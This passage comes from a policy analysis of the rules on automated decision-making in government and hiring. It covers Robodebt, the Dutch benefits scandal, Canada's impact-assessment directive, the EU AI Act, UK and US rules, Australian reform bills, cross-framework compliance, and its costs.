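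Two outside bodies examined Robodebt, but neither stopped it. The Ombudsman relied partly on what officials said. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the rulings, and other people kept paying. The rulings helped the few claimants who had appealed, but the department had no duty to apply them to everyone else.

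### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits to parents in advance. Between about 2005 and 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. Parents who could not prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might owe the full €12,000.

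The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to help choose whom to investigate. The model, trained on past benefit applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, scored new applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model considered whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen and gave officials no reasons for a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. It fined the tax authority another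 €3.7 million the next year over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Such fines mostly move money within the state, so they probably deter a ministry less than a company.

A bias test before launch would have shown that the model gave foreign parents higher scores, but it would not have prevented the ruinous repayments. Those resulted from a strict reading of benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Families would have been ruined even if the model had picked parents at random. Preventing this required a duty to keep repayments in proportion to the error.

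Both governments did this damage without advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do in a spreadsheet, and the Dutch model was far simpler than a modern language model. Whether a law covers such systems therefore depends on how legislators define what it regulates. The EU's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it would cover the Dutch model but not Robodebt. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions could apply to both.

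### Canada's directive, step by step

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* avoids that gap by covering any system, tool or statistical model used to make, or help make, an administrative decision about a client. It would apply to a Canadian system like Robodebt, and probably also to a federal department that ranks job applicants with the CV tool. The directive is an internal government policy, so it doesn't bind private companies or provincial governments.

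The department first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, early in the design phase. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of those points, and questions about the effects on people for up to 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail.

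The risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine the impact level. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose the department using the CV tool scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which makes the tool Level III. If its precautions also earn 62 of the 77 available points, they pass the 80% mark, which lowers the risk score to 80.75, or 48%, and makes the tool Level II. At Level III a person must make the final decision on each of the 900 applicants whose CVs nobody reads, while at Level II the software may reject them by itself.

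The table shows the duties in the 2023 version of the directive. The government amended it in June 2025, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | One expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide | None |
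| III, high | 51–75% | One expert | The notice and a description of the system | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Two experts | The notice and a description of the system | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. It must also explain more at higher levels. At Level I it need only publish a general explanation of common results, but by Level III it must give everyone who is refused a benefit an explanation of their own decision.

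Some duties apply at every level. The department must test for bias, consult its lawyers from the start and tell people how to challenge a decision. If it licenses software from a vendor, it must secure the government's right to test the product and to let outsiders audit it. New York's bias auditors have no such access to vendors' systems.

The department completes the questionnaire again before launch and publishes the result. The immigration department, for example, has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules, but an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record, and only an officer can refuse a visa. The department rated the software Level II, which covers 44 to 84 risk points on the current scale. It therefore had to obtain a peer review and post a notice,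 but the directive did not require an officer to confirm each finding of eligibility.

That rating seems reasonable, because an applicant mainly loses time if the software fails to classify their application as routine. The same model should have a higher level if it could refuse applicants. The directive relies on the department to repeat the assessment when it changes what the software is allowed to do.

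The scoring has weaknesses. Departments answer the questions about their own projects and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. On a question about risk, not knowing makes a system look safer. The 15% deduction for precautions is also blunt, because one more point can lower a system by a whole level even if the precaution that earned it has nothing to do with the system's main danger. Publication partly offsets these weaknesses, since a journalist or a union can dispute the answers.

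A department that ignores the directive may face measures from the Treasury Board. The directive gives the person affected no right to compensation, but she can still ask a court to review the decision. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems they had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 comply with the amended text, according to Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*.

### What the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States require

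Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The duty also applies to private companies that provide public services, and to banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

A city council that wanted to rank job applicants with the CV tool would have to describe how and how often it would use the tool, which groups the tool would affect and how it could harm them, who would oversee it, and what the council would do if something went wrong, including how applicants could complain. A private employer using the same tool would not have to do this. The council would also have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and put a summary in the EU database, though summaries from police and migration authorities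 are not made public.

Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, Article 27 produces no score, and nothing in it automatically forbids a use that looks dangerous. It also requires no peer review. Its advantage is that it is law, but each country sets the penalties, as it does for Article 86, and decides how far to fine its own authorities.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form for describing software, not an assessment of its risks. Central government departments, and many of the agencies that deliver public services for them, must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and how people can appeal. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for departments in 2024 through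 policy, not legislation. Its use is voluntary for local councils and police forces.

The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, introduced by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, would also have required public authorities to carry out impact assessments. It did not become law, but concerns about public authorities' use of these systems continue. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard in its inquiry that AI was being used to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

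In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing a Biden-era one. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An AI ranking that led a federal agency to reject 900 applicants would meet that definition. The agency must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing, for instance if they would seriously obstruct important work. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

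| Rule | Would it have covered Robodebt's averaging? | Assessment before use | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes, with a score | The assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No | Yes, from December 2027 | A summary, with exceptions |
| UK recording standard | Probably | No | A record of each tool |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No, because it excludes software that only follows human-written rules | Yes, for high-impact AI | A list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |

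### How many systems have public bodies assessed?

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. This was five years after the benefits scandal became a national issue. Many of the systems were experiments or did harmless office work, but an organisation can't be sure which systems are harmless without assessing them.

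In 2024, the researcher Joanna Redden published a register of about 300 Canadian government projects using AI or automation. At the time, departments had published 18 impact assessments. Projects without a published assessment did not necessarily break the directive, which excludes tools that play no part in decisions about people and did not originally apply to systems older than April 2020. The government's register, published in November 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems.

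British departments were also slow to publish records. A parliamentary committee counted 33 in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became compulsory. The National Audit Office had earlier found 74 uses of AI in a survey of 87 public bodies, some of which the standard did not cover.

American agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024 and classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. For about 200 of these, the agencies received up to an extra year to carry out the safeguards that the rules then required.

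The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, says that four disclosed that they automate decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy. Some of the 23 may never have used their power to automate. The reviewers found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two agencies, but they did not ask the agencies.

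These counts measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the five countries. They also share the "null compliance" problem of New York's bias audits, because a missing record doesn't prove a breach. The Dutch auditors learned more because they could ask every organisation which systems it used. A register that relies on departments to volunteer their systems will miss those they have reason to hide.

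### Australia after Robodebt

The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. *No more Robodebt*, in The Medical Republic, reports a speech by the member of parliament Kate Chaney, who said the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, in iTnews, reports that in July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework.

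In the meantime, an Australian government policy of December 2025 requires impact assessments for AI, but *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) points out that it does not cover other software. The policy would not have applied to Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their software makes with personal data, according to *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026). These descriptions are general, so they won't tell a benefit claimant whether software decided her case.

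Australian statutes usually specify who is responsible for an automated decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises that laws treat such a decision as that of a named person, typically a minister or the head of the agency. This prevents an agency from blaming the software, but a minister who is legally responsible for 100,000 decisions may not have seen any of them.

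Aged care has shown that involving a person in an automated decision can achieve little if that person cannot change the result. In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use a tool that determines how much support an older person receives. An assessor visits the person and enters the answers, but at first could not change the result, even if it looked wrong. Chaney writes that on review an official could only assess the person again and enter the new answers into the same tool. The department had received 834 requests for review by July, iTnews reports. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed people to override the tool, but only when its result is "clearly incorrect".

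In August 2026, Parliament passed a bill extending automation in disability support. According to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), the bill lets computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, had called it baffling that the bill allowed this with so few safeguards after Robodebt. They wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate.

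Chaney, an independent, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) outlines its main provisions. Federal agencies would have to:

- assess the risks before automating a significant decision;
- leave discretionary judgements to people, with some exceptions;
- tell people when software was involved and explain the result;
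- let a person override the software in high-risk cases;
- list their systems in a public register.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could review and audit the systems. Like the Canadian directive, the bill covers simple software as well as AI, but it would have the force of law.

The bill would have made Robodebt harder to run, because the department would have had to assess the averaging method, list the system and tell people how it had calculated their debts. Officials who misled the Ombudsman in 2017 might also have misled a risk assessor. But an auditor who tested Robodebt on the case of the woman who worked for half the year would have found the error in minutes, whatever officials had said about it. The power to audit is therefore probably the most valuable part of the bill, provided the Ombudsman has the staff to test systems directly.

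The bill is unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, and according to the Kyabram Free Press, the government does not expect to support it while working on its own bill. The attorney-general's department finished a public consultation on the subject in January 2025 and was still consulting 20 months later.

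## Can one compliance programme satisfy several frameworks?

An employer that hires in Paris, London, Denver, Los Angeles, New York and Seoul can reuse much of its compliance work, including test results, version histories and staff training. But no single certificate or procedure will satisfy every law, because the rules on independent audits, opt-outs and sensitive data differ from place to place. Several papers published in 2026 propose one structure for meeting the main frameworks, but there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

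### One hiring tool, seven sets of rules

The table assumes that the vendor's tool ranks 1,000 applicants and that nobody reads the 900 lowest-ranked CVs. It includes the Colorado and California rules that start in January 2027 and the AI Act duties that start in December 2027.

| Framework | Audit | Documentation | Explanation | Human review | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Vendor assesses its own tool | Vendor's technical file; logs; employer's data protection impact assessment | On request | On request after an automated rejection; general oversight of the tool | Employer, for discrimination or data protection breaches |
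| United Kingdom | None | Employer's data protection impact assessment | Notice of the decision; the tool's logic on request | On request after an automated rejection | Employer, as in the EU; vendor's position unclear |
| Colorado | None | Vendor and employer keep records for three years | Within 30 days of the rejection, without a request | On request after the rejection, if commercially reasonable | Penalties; claims under discrimination law |
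| California | No bias audit | Employer's risk assessment | On request | Opt-out or appeal to a person, with an exception for hiring | Penalties; discrimination claims against the employer and perhaps the vendor |
| New York City | Yearly, by an outside auditor | Published summary of the audit | Advance notice, but no reasons | None | Penalties; claims under discrimination law |
| South Korea | None | Vendor's records of its safety measures | On request, from the employer | Vendor's plan for oversight; applicant can ask for a review | Employer, under data protection law |
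| OECD guidance | Independent testing where possible | Records of data, code and tests | Main factors behind the ranking | Possible as a remedy | None; complaint to a National Contact Point |

No jurisdiction is the strictest on every requirement. New York City requires the most independent audit, the EU requires the fullest documentation, and Colorado applicants get an explanation without having to ask. A company that follows EU law therefore can't assume it meets the other jurisdictions' requirements.

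Some records are useful almost everywhere. Suppose the vendor and employer record which version of the tool ranked each group of applicants, which settings the employer chose, and how many men and women reached the top 100. These records would help the vendor monitor the tool as the EU requires and help either company defend a discrimination claim. They would also meet much of Colorado's record-keeping duty and provide the figures for New York's audit. But an employer can't keep a French applicant's name and individual rank for three years just because Colorado has a three-year rule.

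One rejection letter could also satisfy more than one law. Colorado requires the letter to describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and to explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer. If the letter also lists which of the applicant's data the tool used and explains how they affected her rank, it would meet most of the EU's requirements. Colorado also lets lenders use the notice they send under federal credit law, if it contains what the state requires. California accepts a risk assessment written for another law if it covers everything the state's own regulations require.

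The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review is a good starting point for training reviewers. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not simply default to it. A recruiter who meets this definition would probably also pass California's test and the UK regulator's draft test. However, the California and UK tests concern review before a rejection, whereas Colorado provides for review afterwards. An employer that reads every CV carefully may therefore still owe rejected applicants in Colorado a second review.

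New York's audit is the hardest item to share across frameworks. The vendor's own tests for the EU don't satisfy New York's requirement, because its staff aren't independent. The New York audit also uses US federal racial categories that fit European populations badly, and it can leave out age and disability, which the vendor has to consider in the EU.

### What a mapping can and cannot show

A mapping, also called a crosswalk, matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) maps ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act. Dhiman extracted roles, risks, controls and types of evidence from the official texts and other literature, matched them across the three frameworks, and grouped them under eight subjects. The human oversight group, for example, includes Article 14 of the AI Act, NIST's Govern function and some controls from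 the ISO standard's annex. A company would then keep one register of controls and evidence, with each item linked to every framework it applies to.

The vendor could enter its bias test in that register once and link it to all three frameworks. This would save duplicate work, but the link shows only that the frameworks deal with the same subject, not that the test was good enough for any of them. If a career break still lowers an applicant's ranking by 15 places, the vendor can't use the link to decide whether that is lawful.

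Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance. The frameworks can also produce different risk ratings. A company following NIST's method might rate the ranking tool's remaining risk as low, but the tool would still be high-risk in the EU because hiring is on the Annex III list. Dhiman therefore records both results instead of averaging them.

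A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42005 describes how to assess the effects of an individual system, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that companies can't be certified against it. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), researchers did assess an individual system, one that recognises facial emotions, against a catalogue of criteria, but they concluded that this did not amount to the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

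The certificate may still save work later. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, some of the European standards being prepared adapt ISO texts, so a certified vendor will already have done much of what they require. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, for AI built into regulated products, the Commission must now request single standards that cover both the AI Act and product safety law. This won't help the ranking tool's vendor, since no such product law applies to its software.

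Other mappings are looser than Dhiman's. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) matches its controls to the AI Act by purpose rather than article by article. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and combined the results into an architecture, which they describe as a synthesis, not a validated tool. They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

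The strongest evidence that a single compliance programme works would come from comparing companies that use one with similar companies that handle each law separately. Dhiman leaves that comparison to future research. Both of Dhiman's worked examples also follow a single organisation. This simplification matters for hiring, because the vendor and the employer each hold part of the evidence and neither can complete the register alone.

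Mappings also go out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that the AI Act's high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed them a few days before that date. A vendor that relied on their paper and had not yet met those duties would wrongly think it was breaking the law. Etemad's SCITUS framework, which adapts NIST's framework to Canadian law, grew from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026. Anyone who adopts such a framework also has to keep it up to date.

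The legal benefits of following a framework can disappear too. Colorado's 2024 law would have given a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state repealed the law before anyone could use the defence. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that complying with the replacement law is no defence to claims under other laws, such as discrimination law.

### Testing for bias without breaking privacy law

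To check whether its tool disadvantages disabled people or ethnic minorities, an employer has to know which applicants belong to those groups. The GDPR prohibits using such sensitive data, with limited exceptions. *EU Digital Laws* links this tension between the AI Act and the GDPR to their different purposes, since the AI Act regulates product safety and the GDPR protects individual rights over personal data. Sex and age aren't in the GDPR's sensitive category, so the employer can compare men and women under the ordinary rules.

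Since the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, employers too can use such data to test for bias. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* allows this only if the testing is strictly necessary and the company meets several conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough;
- the company protects the data, for example by pseudonymising them and restricting access;
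- no other party receives or can see the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

In the amendment's preamble, the European Union says it included deployers because their own actions can create bias. In the hiring example, the employer's choice to read only 100CVs might create bias. The legal basis already applies, so companies can test before the high-risk duties start. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in January to keep the strict necessity test, and the final text keeps it.

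The ban on sharing makes it difficult to run a New York audit on European applicants, because an employer could not simply hand their ethnic data to an outside auditor. The employer might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but the article doesn't say so.

Deletion is also a problem because it prevents the employer from combining results across hiring rounds. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 applicants say they have a disability. If the tool treated them like everyone else, about three would reach the top 100. Only one does, but a result that low would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the employer has learned little. If the same thing happened in ten rounds, 10 of 300 would reach the top group instead of the expected 30, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

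The employer can add up the results of ten rounds without keeping anyone's name, as long as it saves the totals. But if the vendor changes the tool, the employer can't test the new version on the same applicants to see whether the bias has gone. To do that, it would need to keep the CVs and disability data longer and explain why that was strictly necessary.

### Opt-outs, definitions and contracts

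California requires many businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer, although some hiring tools are exempt. The notice Californians receive beforehand must also describe what happens to those who opt out (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado has no such opt-out.

For simplicity, the employer could offer an opt-out everywhere. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants used it, a recruiter spending two minutes on each CV would need less than three and a half hours to review them. She would also need a fair way to compare those 100 people with the ones the tool had ranked. In the EU, the offer wouldn't make the other 900 decisions lawful, because an applicant who doesn't opt out has not explicitly consented.

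Frameworks can also use similar words for different duties. If an employer retrains the ranking tool on its own promotion records, EU law may treat this as a "substantial modification" and the employer as a provider. In Colorado, an "intentional and substantial modification" has to change what the tool is for, and a company that adapts a tool only for internal use is not a developer. The same retraining could therefore give the employer a provider's full duties in the EU without giving it a developer's duties in Colorado. "Audit" also has different meanings. FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) explains that California requires some businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit, which is unrelated to New York's bias audit.

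Colorado's treatment of human review may diverge further from California's. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that in August the state asked the public which of two tests should determine when its law covers a tool. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the October draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. An employer could rebut this by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. In California, a proper review of that kind takes the decision outside the regulations from the start.

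Contracts also need local versions. A British vendor's contract might require customers to reimburse it for any discrimination claims. According to Morrison Foerster, Colorado's law voids such a clause if it protects a company from the consequences of its own discriminatory conduct in using the technology. A vendor that uses its British contract in Colorado may therefore have to pay those claims itself.

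### How much does compliance cost?

The most detailed official cost estimate is the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, completed in 2025. It puts the total cost of the state's new privacy regulations at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses. A typical business would pay $6,058 to $65,312 at first, then $20,431 a year.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The total is about $92,000 per business over ten years, but $20,431 a year would be more than $200,000. Many businesses must therefore pay far less than the "typical" one. The estimate also covers cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the rules on automated decisions.

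The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that a draft of its regulations would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. Notices and opt-outs for automated decisions accounted for $0.8 billion of this, according to a critique from the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024). CalChamber objected that the agency had counted only wages and payments to contractors, and had ignored how consumers and businesses would react to the rules. The agency later narrowed the regulations, so the 2024 figures are now too high, whatever the merits of that objection.

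The agency's 2025 statement also estimates benefits of $282 billion over ten years, but that figure covers only reduced cybercrime. The statement doesn't estimate the value of fairer hiring, so it can't show whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost.

European estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on whether a company already has a quality management system. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a high-risk AI system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), one reason for the difference is that Mueller included setting up a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of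 euros. Commission staff called that misleading because most companies making AI already had one.

Each assumption can be right for some vendors. A medical software company probably has a quality system already, while a start-up with eight employees and a ranking tool probably doesn't. If the start-up spends €300,000 on one and has 10 customers, it would need to recover €30,000 from each, compared with €600 for a vendor with 500 customers.

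There is even less evidence about how much a shared programme would save. Etemad writes that organisations report spending 12 to 16 weeks on separate assessments for different Canadian jurisdictions and producing three to five disconnected sets of documents. That suggests some waste, but Etemad's company developed the framework meant to reduce it. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has not published any quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses.

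### Should countries agree on common requirements?

Common requirements would help small vendors most, because they can't spread the cost of legal advice over hundreds of customers. Common requirements would also let employers compare results across tools. An employer choosing between a Korean tool and a French one could compare selection rates for men and women if both vendors had calculated them in the same way. Crenshaw argues on business grounds that Colorado should bring its rules closer to other federal and state laws.

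Some alignment happens without a treaty. Dhiman describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt the EU's requirements worldwide because keeping one standard is simpler. A vendor that stops its hiring tool from penalising career breaks in order to sell it in Europe will probably sell the same tool in Texas. Applicants' rights to explanations and reviews don't spread as easily, because an employer in Texas gains little by offering them when no law there requires it.

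One argument for letting frameworks vary by country is that laws and populations differ. Even within Canada, Etemad counts five regulatory regimes that a national organisation may face. In June 2026 the federal government confirmed that it would not propose another general AI law. Countries also disagree about how much privacy to give up for better bias testing, and a technical standard can't settle that question.

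Calls to align frameworks often also favour looser or stricter rules. Among other changes, Crenshaw wants Colorado to let employers name categories of data sources instead of the sources themselves, and to give them 45 days instead of 15 to tell applicants which other companies hold their data. These changes would make compliance easier, but rejected applicants would get less information and wait longer for some of it. Consumer groups including EPIC asked the state for stronger rules.

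Etemad discusses a compromise in which countries share technical standards and measurement methods but add their own rules. For hiring tools, they could agree on how to identify software versions and count selections, while each country decided which disparities are unlawful and whether applicants may opt out. The shared standards and methods would still have to be easy to correct. If New York's median test had become an international standard, employers everywhere could have reported good ratios for tools that favour men at the top of the ranking.
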